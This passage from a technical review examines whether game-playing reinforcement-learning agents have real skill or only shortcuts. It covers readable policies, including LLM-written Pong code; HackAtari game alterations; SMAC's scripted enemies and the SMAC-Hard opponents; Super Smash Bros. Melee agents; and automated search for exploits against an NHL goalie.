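Kohler and colleagues rewrote every policy as plain step-by-step code, then measured its readability in two ways. They used the time needed to compute one action to estimate the effort of following a single decision, and the size of the code to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. A large decision tree can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because a person follows only one branch to find an action but has to read all the branches to know what the policy might do in other situations.

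Their results differed between two Atari games. In Pong, which they described to the students with 20 numbers, a small tree scored more than the 14 points they counted as solving the game. In Seaquest, which took 180 numbers, no student reached the required 2,000 points. On average, the Atari students scored lower than the experts they were copying. The Seaquest result doesn't rule out a readable policy that plays well, since the trees had at most 128 nodes and learned only by imitation.

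*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the same copying method, then cuts branches from the tree to make it easier to read. In both cases, the explanation describes the tree. It applies to the original network only as far as the two behave alike, and Gross and colleagues found that even networks with identical behaviour can depend on different inputs.

### Policies written by language models

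Since 2025, researchers have also had large language models write game-playing policies directly as Python code. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) gave a model starter code, descriptions of the game and a record of how the latest version had played, and asked it to improve the code. After 11 rounds, the Pong program had grown from 49 lines to 131 and scored a perfect 21.

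The program answers the questions that the maps of Greydanus and colleagues left open about their agent. If the ball is at position (x, y) with velocity (dx, dy), the code computes

t = (140 − x) / dx
y_hit = y + dy × t

where 140 is the position of the agent's paddle. It reflects y_hit off the top and bottom walls if necessary and moves the paddle towards the result. The code never refers to the opponent's paddle, and it has no clock, so this agent isn't luring its opponent, copying the opponent's movements or replaying a timed sequence.

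A careful reader can also find oddities that no score would reveal. When the ball is moving away, dx and t are both negative, so the program calculates where the ball came from and moves the paddle toward that spot. Some of the comments in the code are also wrong. They describe one action as moving the paddle down, but the program uses it when the paddle is below its target, and it could hardly win 21–0 if the action didn't move the paddle up. Anyone who read only the comments would think the program moves the paddle away from its target.

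Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, used a similar method with an even simpler result. Their Pong program moves the paddle toward where it predicts the ball will be in five time steps, and keeps the paddle still if it is already within four pixels of that point. The previous version moved the paddle toward the ball's current position, arrived late and scored −8. With the prediction and a smaller margin for staying still, the program scored 18.

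Wilson and colleagues' programs read pixels, but these programs get the positions and speeds of objects from separate software that finds them on the screen. Kuang and colleagues also told the model about some of the game's layout and suggested strategies such as tunnelling in Breakout. The readable part of the policy therefore handles less of the task than a network that starts from the raw screen does.

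### What readability costs in score

The cost depends heavily on the game. The table compares readable programs with the best neural network in the same study's comparison.

| Study | Game | Readable program | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Kung-Fu Master | 57,400 | 40,835 |
| Wilson and colleagues | Pong | 20 | 19.1 |
| Wilson and colleagues | Boxing | 38.4 | 77.3 |
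| Wilson and colleagues | Breakout | 13.2 | 766.8 |
| Wilson and colleagues | Seaquest | 724 | 39,097 |
| Kuang and colleagues | Pong | 21 | 20 |
| Kuang and colleagues | Breakout | 353 | 443 |
| Kuang and colleagues | Space Invaders | 1,200 | 1,383 |

The readable programs do best in games where a short rule is enough, such as repeating a punch or predicting where a ball will land. Their scores also depend heavily on the method used to produce them. In Breakout, the evolved programs, working from pixels, averaged 13.2, while a language model given the objects' positions and some advice produced a program that scored 353.

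Ahmed and colleagues' programs beat a PPO network trained for 20 million steps in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, and lost to it in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The researchers reported the median of three runs, counting only the best game from each, which is a generous measure. Of the 360 games their programs played during development, 72% scored below the best earlier score in the same run.

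They also built controllers for simulated robots. A language model chose the quantities to measure, and a search set the weight of each. The controller for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, covered 212.55 metres in 1,000 steps. Two of its 14 quantities were rhythms that depended only on the time step, and it could have run on these alone, as an open-loop gait. The search instead gave most of the larger weights to measurements of the body's current state, so the runner was mostly adjusting to how it was moving.

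The controller for Humanoid, a simulated person, had a return of 473 in a task meant to reward moving forward. It collected 512 points for staying alive, lost some to other parts of the reward, and typically ended 0.44 metres behind where it started.

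## Changing the game after training

Atrey and colleagues found out what some Atari agents relied on by changing the game and watching how the agents responded. The same approach works without saliency maps or any access to the policy. Researchers train an agent on the standard game, change one thing, and have the agent play the altered game with no further training. The change should either not affect good play, as when the cars in Freeway are given new colours, or make the game easier, as when the cars stand still. If the score falls, the agent was relying on something other than the skill people had inferred from its score.

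Earlier tests mostly used games that were new or harder. In 2018, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling tested DQN on more complex versions of the Atari games it had trained on, and it performed poorly. CoinRun (2019) and Procgen (2020) generate levels by program, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* recounts a well-known example of a misleading score from CoinRun. In training, the agent had to reach a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, agents avoided it and headed for the end.

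A lower score on a harder game is difficult to interpret, because the agent may have the intended skill but not enough of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses on changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged.

### How HackAtari alters a game

The team used an extended version of a tool first described in *HackAtari* (2024). The code of the Atari games is proprietary, so researchers can't edit the rules directly. HackAtari instead overwrites chosen values in the console's memory while the game runs. The 2025 version offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Some change only colours. Others remove the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo, stop the cars in Freeway, or move the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one or three pixels, a shift that players often don't notice.

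Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent that learn from pixels: DQN, three of its relatives (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which is designed for training on many machines at once. Most were pretrained agents published by other researchers. All had trained for 200 million frames. The tests used sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, so an agent that relied on a long memorized sequence of timed moves would already have failed in the standard game.

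The tests covered 17 games with one to four variations each. In every setting, the team ran 10 episodes with each of three random seeds, 30 in all, and reported the interquartile mean. They measured the effect of a change as

performance change = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_orig − R_orig)] / |S_orig − R_orig|

where S is the agent's score, R is the score of random play, and the labels stand for the modified and original games. A value of 0 means that the change made no difference, and −100% means that the agent now does no better than random play.

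The formula subtracts the random-play score because a change to the game can alter how many points are available. In Asterix, replacing the hero with Obelix raises the random score from 219 to 2,063. DQN's score fell 63%, from 10,212 to 3,812, but the formula gives a drop of 82%. Subtracting the random score only partly corrects for the change in available points. IMPALA's score in the same variation rose from 3,543 to 240,218, and much of that increase may come from objects being worth more.

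### Scores before and after the change

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Boxing, fighters swap positions | 92 → 47 | 99 → 57 | 94 → 94 | not tested |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | not tested |
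| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Star Gunner, flying enemies frozen | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 | not tested |

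Most of the drops are far too large to be noise. Even IMPALA lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played, and the other agents did worse. But the effect depends heavily on the change. PPO played Breakout slightly better with red bricks but lost almost all of its performance with a red paddle and ball. IMPALA's Star Gunner score rose more than fivefold when the flying enemies stopped moving, as one would hope when a game gets easier.

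A result from one set of agents may not apply to another set trained with the same method. Beylier and colleagues had also recoloured the bricks in Breakout. At some points in training, their DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while DQN in the 2025 study lost nothing. The two teams may have used different colours, and Beylier and colleagues tested their agents every million steps, so some were only partly trained.

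In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks* reports that punching monkeys on the bottom floor scores more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay there and punch. When HackAtari removes the monkeys, PPO's score falls from 13,525 to 0. This is about as clear as this kind of evidence gets, because researchers had already described the routine and the change removed exactly what it needed. The agents hadn't misjudged the original game, though, since punching was the better way to score.

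### The paddle that follows the ball

The best-studied case is Pong. The console's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's. An agent can therefore hit the ball by lining up its own paddle with the console's, without paying much attention to the ball itself.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* identified this shortcut in January 2024. The researchers trained agents on lists of objects, then converted the policies into decision trees to see why an agent chose each move. In one Pong position, the tree chose a move using the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

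To see how well the shortcut could work, they let a random player run for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every 10 frames. The correlation between the two heights was 99.6%. The paddle may even be the more reliable signal, because the ball flickers on the screen.

They then made the opponent invisible but let it play as usual. Agents that had won easily before now did no better than random play. Both the decision trees and the networks that learned from pixels failed this way, even though saliency maps of the networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles. The ball was as visible as before, so an agent that tracked it would have had little reason to fail.

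Hiding the paddle also produces a picture the network has never seen, which might confuse even an agent that does track the ball. The lazy-enemy variation avoids this problem by freezing the opponent's paddle whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. To do this, HackAtari reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and keeps resetting the paddle to its previous height. Both paddles and the ball look normal, but the opponent's paddle stops showing where the ball is just when the agent needs to know. The opponent should also be easier to beat, since it no longer gets into position early.

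PPO went from 18 to −15, which is like going from winning 21–3 to losing 6–21. Random play scores −20.62 in both versions, so the performance change is

[(−15 + 20.62) − (18 + 20.62)] / (18 + 20.62) = −33 / 38.62 = −85%.

IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, a change of −10%. It had the second-lowest score of the six agents in standard Pong but the highest against the lazy enemy. Anyone choosing by standard score would have passed over the agent that depended least on the opponent's habits.

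The lazy enemy also changes how rallies develop, because the opponent now starts each return from a different place. An agent that had learned a few familiar rallies might therefore do badly even if it had never used the paddle as a guide. The strongest evidence for the shortcut comes from another experiment in the 2024 study, in which the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These scored 17.5 in standard Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that could see the opponent, and they could also play when the opponent was invisible. So an agent can play Pong well without seeing the opponent, and removing the opponent's paddle from its input before training prevents the failure.

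For the pixel agents, a more direct test would be to shift only the image of the opponent's paddle and leave the real paddle where it is. If the agent's own paddle followed the shifted image, the agent would almost certainly be using the opponent's paddle to decide where to move.

### The human comparison

A change that looks like a simplification to a researcher may not be one, so Blüml and colleagues tested 15 of the variations on people. They recruited players online and analysed results from 128, each of whom played only one game. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, the players spent 15 minutes on the standard game and 15 on the altered one. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaces the maze.

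This is good evidence that most of the changes don't make the games harder for people. It is weaker evidence about how well people and agents adapt, partly because the people had help. Freeway players, for example, could read on the information page that all the cars would be stopped. People also played the altered version last, after almost half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played. The agents got no description and couldn't learn during the test. Nobody played the standard game for a third session, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice alone.

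The people's scores also had less room to fall. They averaged −15.2 in standard Pong, about as low as DQN and PPO scored after their collapse. Against the lazy enemy, people averaged −12.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −17 to −6, which includes the −15 of both agents. In Pong, then, the agents fell from far above the level of a casual player to roughly that level, but in Kangaroo and Seaquest, people clearly beat the agents once the enemies were gone.

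People also bring a lifetime of other experience to the game. A person who sees a red boxer assumes that it fights like any other boxer, while an agent trained only on standard Boxing has seen its own fighter in one colour and has never had a reason to treat colour as irrelevant. The comparison shows that the agents lack something people have, but it can't show whether an agent failed because it was following a routine without real skill or because its skill was real but limited to what it had seen.

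### Narrow skill or empty routine

Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently learn shortcuts and select "the right actions for the wrong reasons". That explanation fits Pong well, but applying it to every drop in score would go too far.

HackAtari altered Boxing in two ways. When the fighters swapped positions, IMPALA still scored 94. A routine that depended on starting in one corner would have failed, so the agent was probably locating both fighters and responding to them. C51 fell from 77 to −16 after the same change, which looks more like a routine tied to the starting position. When IMPALA's own fighter was turned red, IMPALA scored −3. Most likely, it really could box but had a very narrow way of recognising which boxer it controlled.

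In Freeway, an agent's score might even drop because it learned to watch the traffic. PPO made 31 crossings in the standard game but only 7 when HackAtari stopped all the cars and moved some of them to set positions. People averaged 35.8 in that version, and the chicken can only move up and down, so its path must have been clear. Perhaps the agent had learned to wait whenever a car was close, and these cars never drove away. The same agent made 39 crossings in another variation that, judging by its name, stops the cars at the edge of the screen. A player that just holds the joystick up, which earned 21 points in the first ALE tests, would probably do very well with the cars stopped and outscore a player that watches the traffic.

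Other routines that ignore the screen would pass too. The early Centipede program that Wilson and colleagues evolved sits in a corner and fires, whatever the screen shows. No amount of recolouring would alter its score, so its performance change would be 0, the same as a perfectly robust expert's. A steady score is therefore good evidence of skill only if the change to the game would have hurt a simple routine.

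In Seaquest, C51 averaged 123,623 points in the standard game, nearly three times the professional's score, but 0 with the enemies removed. Without enemies, an agent can score only by rescuing divers. C51 probably did bring up full loads of divers in the standard game, because it could hardly have scored over 120,000 points without surfacing for air many times. The zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean that C51 never learned to rescue divers, since it may have learned to do so only when enemies were on the screen.

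Different changes should affect different kinds of agent:

| What the agent does | New colours, same rules | Cue separated from what it stands for | Routine no longer safe or no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one action | No effect | No effect | Collapse |
| Uses a stand-in, such as the opponent's paddle | Depends on what changes colour | Collapse | Little effect |
| Plays well, but only with a familiar picture | Often a collapse | Little effect | Little effect |
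| Plays well in general | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

These are predictions, and real agents will often be mixtures, but trying all three kinds of change teaches a researcher much more than only recolouring the screen. To test the Centipede program, for instance, a researcher could make enemies attack the corner. The researcher could also make a change of similar size in a part of the screen that shouldn't matter. If that hurts the agent as much as moving the supposed cue does, the agent is probably just sensitive to unfamiliar pictures.

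A short period of retraining could also help distinguish a real but narrow skill from an empty routine. An agent with the skill should recover in the altered game much faster than a new agent could learn it, while an agent with only the routine would have little to build on. The 2025 tests allowed no retraining, so they can't show which agents would have recovered quickly.

### Follow-ups and attempts to reduce the drop

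*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that they run on graphics processors and researchers can edit the rules directly. Researchers can move the ladders in Kangaroo, for example, which HackAtari can't do because the ladders' positions aren't in the console's memory. The team trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and tested them on altered versions. Scores mostly fell, even when the change made the game easier. On several games, changing only how objects looked was enough to make agents that learned from pixels fail.

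Those agents trained without sticky actions, so they may have relied on exact repetition more than the 2025 agents did. Delfosse and colleagues also note that small differences between the original games and the rebuilt ones prevent an agent trained on one from directly playing the other. The rebuilt games are meant to play the same way, so the failure looks more like a general sensitivity to detail than reliance on a specific shortcut.

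The same researchers warn that some changes aren't meaningful tests because they alter the goal or the best strategy. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, game behaviour and rewards separately, and keeping simplifications apart from harder variants. By that standard, results from removing the monkeys in Kangaroo and recolouring a boxer shouldn't be averaged together, since removing the monkeys eliminates the source of most of the agent's points, whereas recolouring a boxer doesn't affect the points available.

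Some methods reduce the drop by changing what the agent sees. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes a method that blanks out every pixel that doesn't belong to an object. Blüml and colleagues tested an agent of this type that saw objects only as plain silhouettes. Making the paddle and ball red barely changed its score in Breakout, from 259 to 256, and it still beat the lazy enemy in Pong by 12 points. In Kangaroo, however, it still relied on the punching routine, and its score fell from 8,425 to 0 without the monkeys, just as the ordinary agents' scores had fallen.

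Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents the position of each object relative to the player instead of its position on the screen. If o is an object's position and p is the player's, the agent receives

o − p

and a similar difference for their velocities. A cauldron five pixels to the right of Asterix then looks the same on every platform, so the agent has to learn the right response only once. Over 13 games and five training runs, agents with relative positions lost 4% of their score on HackAtari variations, compared with 30% for otherwise identical agents with screen positions. They also did better in the standard games, rising from 0.54 to 1.10 of the human level.

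That is a large improvement, but the agents get their object positions from software that reads the console's memory, and a person has to choose which object to measure from. Using relative positions also doesn't remove the Pong shortcut, because the opponent's paddle still follows the ball. Removing it requires either hiding the opponent from the agent or training on games in which the opponent's paddle doesn't always follow the ball.

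*Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) instead repairs brittle policies by editing an explicit, executable store of knowledge. Researchers can also vary the game during training. This takes little time because the rebuilt games run so fast that a PPO agent can get through 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. But if an agent has trained with lazy opponents and red boxers, those variations no longer show how it handles unfamiliar changes, so researchers need to keep other variations back for the test. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may overfit to HackAtari's variations as the benchmark becomes popular. They still believe that if an agent trained only on the original game could handle all of a large enough set of variations, it would probably be pursuing the intended goal.

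## Replacing the built-in opponent

The lazy-enemy test changed one habit of Pong's computer paddle. Researchers can also replace an opponent entirely and check whether agents that beat the old one can beat the new one. If the new opponent is no stronger, an agent that fights well in general should keep winning, but one that has only learned a best response to the old opponent's rules may start losing, even though the map, units and controls are the same.

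Much of this work uses the StarCraft battles of SMAC, whose opponent turned out to be doing much less than its label suggested.

### An army with one order

SMAC's designers said that StarCraft II's built-in AI, set to "very difficult", controls the enemy army. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) built *SMAClite*, a lightweight copy of SMAC that runs without StarCraft, so they needed to know how the enemy behaved. Its behavior looked too simple for a strong AI.

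They checked this in three battles. They fixed the random seed so that chance events would be the same every time, and had agents that chose random actions fight the enemy at each difficulty level. The enemy units behaved identically at every level, and the agents' rewards matched to at least the tenth decimal place. The behaviour and rewards still didn't change when the researchers removed the AI player, leaving nobody in control of the enemy units.

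Michalski and colleagues concluded that the built-in AI never gives these units an order. A script in each map file gives them their only order, which is to attack-move to a certain point, usually where the agents' units start. A unit on attack-move moves to its destination, attacks anything it meets on the way, and stands guard when it arrives.

This evidence is unusually clean because even one different order would probably have changed which units hit which, and therefore the rewards. The test covered only three battles and only random play, so the AI could have intervened against better agents. But *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same standing order in the map files. Such a predictable enemy also helps explain why Ellis and colleagues could train winning teams that were given only the time step.

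Michalski and colleagues gave the enemies in their copy the same order, trained teams there, and then tested the teams in the original SMAC without retraining. A return of 20 normally means a team has destroyed the whole enemy army. Returns fell from 20.25 to 4.48 in corridor, where six zealots hold a narrow passage against 24 zerglings, and from 20 to 8.96 in 3s5z. Only one of the six teams did as well in the original as in the copy.

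The researchers point out that every team did better in the original after training than before, so something useful carried over. They also noticed that StarCraft's own zerglings are much better at surrounding the zealots. But the agents' units also move and attack a little differently in the two versions, so the enemy's better play can't account for the whole drop. Still, these teams depended heavily on exactly how the units carried out their orders.

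### One script, two scripts

Deng and colleagues found a weakness in the enemy's standing order. Enemy units can get stuck if they reach the agents' starting point without being drawn into a fight, so a team can hide, wait for them to arrive, and attack them one at a time. Many trained teams win 3s5z_vs_3s6z this way, which is supposed to be one of the hardest battles. As with the gopher, a fixed routine beats this enemy because it never changes its plan.

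Deng and colleagues tested how much a team's skill depends on the enemy's rules by writing two simple scripts for 10m_vs_11m, a battle of ten marines against eleven. The enemy fires at the nearest marine in one script and at the weakest in the other. They trained teams for 2 million steps with QMIX and MAPPO, the two algorithms that Ellis and colleagues had used.

QMIX and MAPPO each won all or nearly all of their battles against either script alone. When the enemy chose between the scripts at random, QMIX won 36.88% and MAPPO won 39.38%.

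The recordings suggest that this happens because the two enemy scripts call for nearly opposite responses. If the enemy fires at the nearest marine, a wounded marine should step back. If it fires at the weakest, the wounded marine should step forward and draw fire while the others shoot. A team therefore has to work out which enemy it is facing.

In the notation used earlier for best responses, training against a mixture means maximising

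J(μ) = Σ_k p_k × V(μ, ν_k)

where μ is the team's policy, ν_k is script k, and p_k is the probability of meeting that script. With two equally likely scripts, a team that always beat one and always lost to the other would score 50%. Both algorithms did worse than that, so neither can have been winning more than about 79% of its battles against either script. Some of the drop must therefore come from slower learning, and not only from the difficulty of telling the scripts apart.

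### How SMAC-Hard writes its opponents

SMAC-Hard extends this idea to the 23 battles that come with SMAC, a longer list than the usual 14. Deng and colleagues switched off the standing order and had large language models write new scripts:

1. A planner model receives the map, the unit data and the task, and proposes a strategy for each side.
2. Coder models turn the two strategies into Python programs, built as decision trees.
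3. The programs fight each other, and a critic model studies the results and suggests improvements.
4. Once both sides' win rates settle down, the researchers keep the script as an opponent.

During play, the enemy picks one of its scripts at random, with equal probabilities by default. SMACv2, the earlier replacement for SMAC, randomised the units and starting positions, but the enemy still followed the scripted order in the map file. A team could therefore need to use its observations in SMACv2 and still learn only how to beat one kind of enemy.

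Deng and colleagues tested five algorithms. QMIX, QPLEX and LDSA estimate how much reward each action will bring, while MAPPO and HAPPO adjust the policy directly. The table shows the average of each algorithm's published win rates over the 23 battles, assuming that one QPLEX entry, printed without its decimal point, means 83%.

| Algorithm | Default enemy, 2 million steps | Mixed enemy, 2 million steps | Mixed enemy, 10 million steps | Trained on default for 10 million steps, tested on mixed |
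|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 78% | 38% | 58% | 12% |
| QPLEX | 65% | 31% | 33% | 8% |
| LDSA | 87% | 40% | 59% | not tested |
| MAPPO | 76% | 42% | 57% | 11% |
| HAPPO | 73% | 26% | 37% | 5% |

The first two columns show that the mixed enemy is harder to learn to beat, but that might be only because the new scripts are stronger. The last two columns are a better comparison because the test and the amount of training are the same, and only the training enemy differs. QMIX won 58% of its battles after training on the mixed enemy and 12% after training on the default one.

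The gap is widest in some of the easiest battles, such as 3m, where three marines fight three marines. Against the mixed scripts, QMIX won 99% of these battles after training on those scripts, but only 1% after training on the default enemy. The scripts are therefore beatable, and the default-trained team had learned little general skill with marines.

Not every failure supports that conclusion. In 2m_vs_1z, two marines fight a zealot, which has to get close to attack. The default zealot turns on whichever marine is shooting, so the marines can take turns shooting and keep it running back and forth. The new zealot keeps chasing one marine, which has to run without making a mistake while the other shoots. No algorithm won a single battle against the new zealot, even after 10 million steps of training against it. The new zealot may be too hard for these algorithms, so the fact that a team trained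 on the default zealot also won no battles adds little evidence.

Some skills did carry over. In three of the battles, three stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face three, four or five zealots. The best way to win is to kite, which means repeatedly walking away and turning to shoot. MAPPO teams trained on the default enemy won 41%, 45% and 54% of these battles against the new scripts. Deng and colleagues suggest that an outnumbered team has to learn proper kiting, while a team facing only three zealots can win by charging in. The pattern doesn't hold for every algorithm, since QMIX did best against four zealots and HAPPO won no battles against four or five. But it makes sense that kiting would carry over, because it depends much more on how zealots fight than on how they choose targets.

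### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer algorithms do better against the mixed scripts. *MARPO* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports win rates from 74% to 100% in six SMAC-Hard battles after 10 million steps. Its algorithm extends MAPPO by letting later steps in a battle influence how it updates earlier decisions. It averages 92%, compared with 84% for MAPPO in the same study. Deng and colleagues found an average of 85% for MAPPO in those battles, so the baseline seems sound and the improvement is moderate. The six battles do not include those where every earlier algorithm struggled, such as corridor and MMM2.

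Jo, Lee and Han (2026), in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also beat all their comparison algorithms in three SMAC-Hard battles. Their method keeps track of the second- and third-best actions, so that a team can switch quickly when its idea of the best action changes. In 5m_vs_6m, for example, the team first favoured attacking at once and later learned to move into a better formation. (Their main results come from a set called SMAC-Hard+, which consists of ordinary SMAC battles with the default enemy.)

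Both studies trained and tested on the same mixture of scripts. A high win rate in these studies shows that one policy can cope with several known enemies, which a default SMAC score does not show. The win rate doesn't measure how the policy handles a new enemy.

*SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) extended SMAC-Hard with opposing teams that had learned to fight using three different algorithms, and also included built-in opponents. It tested agents against the opponents they had trained against ("seen") and against only opponents that had not appeared in training ("unseen").

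SLICR's agents use their own observations to estimate the other side's strategy and choose actions accordingly. The researchers also trained a simpler version that learns a single strategy meant to work against every opponent.

| Battle | Adapting, seen | Adapting, unseen | Single strategy, seen | Single strategy, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 99% | 89% | 96% | 87% |
| 2s3z | 98% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
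| 3s_vs_3z | 100% | 86% | 98% | 87% |

These are high win rates against unseen teams. LIAM, an older method that also models its opponents, rarely beat such teams in 3s_vs_3z. But the single strategy did nearly as well as the adapting one, so modelling the opponent doesn't seem to be the main reason for SLICR's lead. The extra reward that SLICR derives from a formal statement of the goal may have mattered more.

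Adapting helped much more in a football task, where the agent had to run from midfield and score. Against seen opponents, the adapting version scored 47 goals in 100 attempts and the single strategy scored 12. Against unseen opponents, they scored 37 and 14. So small StarCraft battles may not be a very demanding test of whether an agent can recognize its opponent's strategy, even against learned teams. The unseen teams may also have resembled the seen ones, since a handful of algorithms produced them all.

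### Two ways to beat the same fighter

*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes two policies with similar scores and very different play. Super Smash Bros. Melee is a fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a platform. An agent gained a point for knocking out its opponent, lost a point for being knocked out, and gained or lost a little for damage dealt or taken.

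The researchers trained Q-learners and actor-critics against the game's built-in AI at its highest difficulty. The Q-learners estimated the value of each action, as QMIX does, and the actor-critics adjusted the policy directly, as MAPPO does. Both beat the AI and reached similar average rewards within a day.

The actor-critics attacked and counter-attacked, much as people do. The Q-learners stood at the edge of the platform and let the enemy begin a two-part attack. The first blow cost the agent a little reward, but the second missed and carried the enemy over the edge, which earned the agent a full knockout. The Q-learners consistently found this trick.

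The actor-critics' play looked more normal, but Firoiu and colleagues write that neither kind of agent would challenge even a low-level competitive player. They give no match results for this, but their explanation is plausible: the game's AI follows a narrow strategy that has little in common with how experienced people play. If they are right, normal-looking play was no better a sign of general skill than the score was.

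They then trained an actor-critic against older copies of itself. After two weeks, they took it to two major tournaments, where it came out ahead of all ten ranked players listed in the results, with 65 knockouts to their 36. Some of that success probably came from its reaction time of 33 milliseconds. People need over 200, and agents trained with a delay of six to ten frames played much worse.

Even this agent had a strange weakness. One player found that if he crouched at the edge of the stage, the agent wouldn't attack and would eventually fall off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues suspect that it had never encountered such behaviour, because it had only played copies of itself. They later trained six networks against one another, each playing a different character, and these didn't behave so oddly. New agents trained against the six found no similar trick, so the researchers tentatively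 considered the problem solved.

### Looking for holes in a computer goalie

At Electronic Arts, human testers look for ways to score too easily against the computer-controlled goalie in the ice hockey game NHL 26. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do the same on a development version of the game. Each agent controlled one forward against the goalie and earned reward for goals, with smaller rewards for good chances and for moving the puck towards the net. It used the same buttons and sticks as a person, and the researchers limited how often it could act so that it wouldn't rely on superhuman reactions.

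They first ran the training 20 times, each with a different random seed. Nine runs ended with a snap shot from the left side of the goal, and eleven with a backhand shot from the right, always from similar positions.

Twenty successful runs with new seeds show that the training works reliably, but not that the agents can score in many ways or that the goalie has only two weaknesses. Training maximizes reward in every run, so the agents keep learning the same few shots until someone fixes the goalie or changes the reward.

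Fuchs and colleagues changed the reward. Their method, RAID, trains agents one after another:

1. Train an agent until it scores on 90% of its attempts or stops improving.
2. Let it score 100 goals, and record the average position of the shot and the most common type of shot.
3. Train a new agent that gets no reward for the same type of shot within 2 metres of a recorded position.
4. Add the new agent's shot to the list and repeat.

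The list leaves out any strategy that scores less than 10% of the time. In the first ten rounds, RAID found the two original shots and eight others. It found unexpected ways to get the puck into the net without shooting, which at first confused the researchers' record-keeping. A 30-round run took 48 hours and produced 19 strategies, only three of them in the last 11 rounds.

Six of the strategies from the first trial matched exploits that human testers had already found and that were still present in the outdated version of the game the researchers used. This is good evidence that RAID finds weaknesses that matter to the game's developers. The number of strategies is weaker evidence because it depends on the 2-metre rule. In one round, about a third of the agent's shots fell outside the circle around its average position, so later agents could still earn reward for copying those shots.

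RAID can't distinguish an exploit from a good hockey move the designers intended, so a person has to review the results. It also can't confirm that a repair has worked, because a new run might miss the old exploit by chance. Replaying the old agent doesn't help either. Even a slight change in the goalie's behaviour can make that agent fail without removing the weakness, and a human tester could probably adjust and find it again.

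### When beating the supplied opponent is the job

The researchers in the NHL study wanted the agent to find a trick that works against the game's goalie, even if it works against no other. People who buy the game will face that goalie, and some will look for the same trick, so it doesn't matter here whether the agent would fail against a different one.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HLSMAC*, design StarCraft battles around such tricks, with enemies that react to events through hand-written triggers. In one battle, 14 enemy units attack the team's undefended base while its seven zealots are far away. If the zealots approach the enemy's base, every attacker immediately turns back to defend it. The attackers travel at different speeds, so they arrive in small groups that the zealots can defeat one by one. The team is meant to discover this plan, which comes from a Chinese stratagem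 about saving a besieged city by attacking the besieger's capital. The plan would fail against an enemy that ignored the threat and kept attacking.

Beating the built-in opponent, or even exploiting it, is a legitimate task when that opponent is the one that matters. SMAC's default enemy is also the same for everyone, which should make it easier to compare algorithms fairly.

The default enemy can be a poor test of how well algorithms learn to cooperate. In 3s_vs_3z, all five algorithms that Deng and colleagues tested won at least 98% of their battles against it after 2 million steps, so they looked equally good. Against the mixed scripts, MAPPO won 99.8% and HAPPO won 0.2%. HAPPO's win rate rose to 49% with more training.

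### What varied opponents still miss

Training and testing an agent against several opponents makes it much harder for the agent to succeed with a single trick. If the opponents call for different responses, the agent also has to notice what its opponent is doing. For example, firing from cover won't be enough if some enemies wait and others charge.

An average over opponents can still hide a complete failure. Under the formula for J(μ), an agent that faces ten equally likely scripts can win 90% of its games while losing every game against one script. Publishing the win rate against each script, or just the lowest one, would reveal this.

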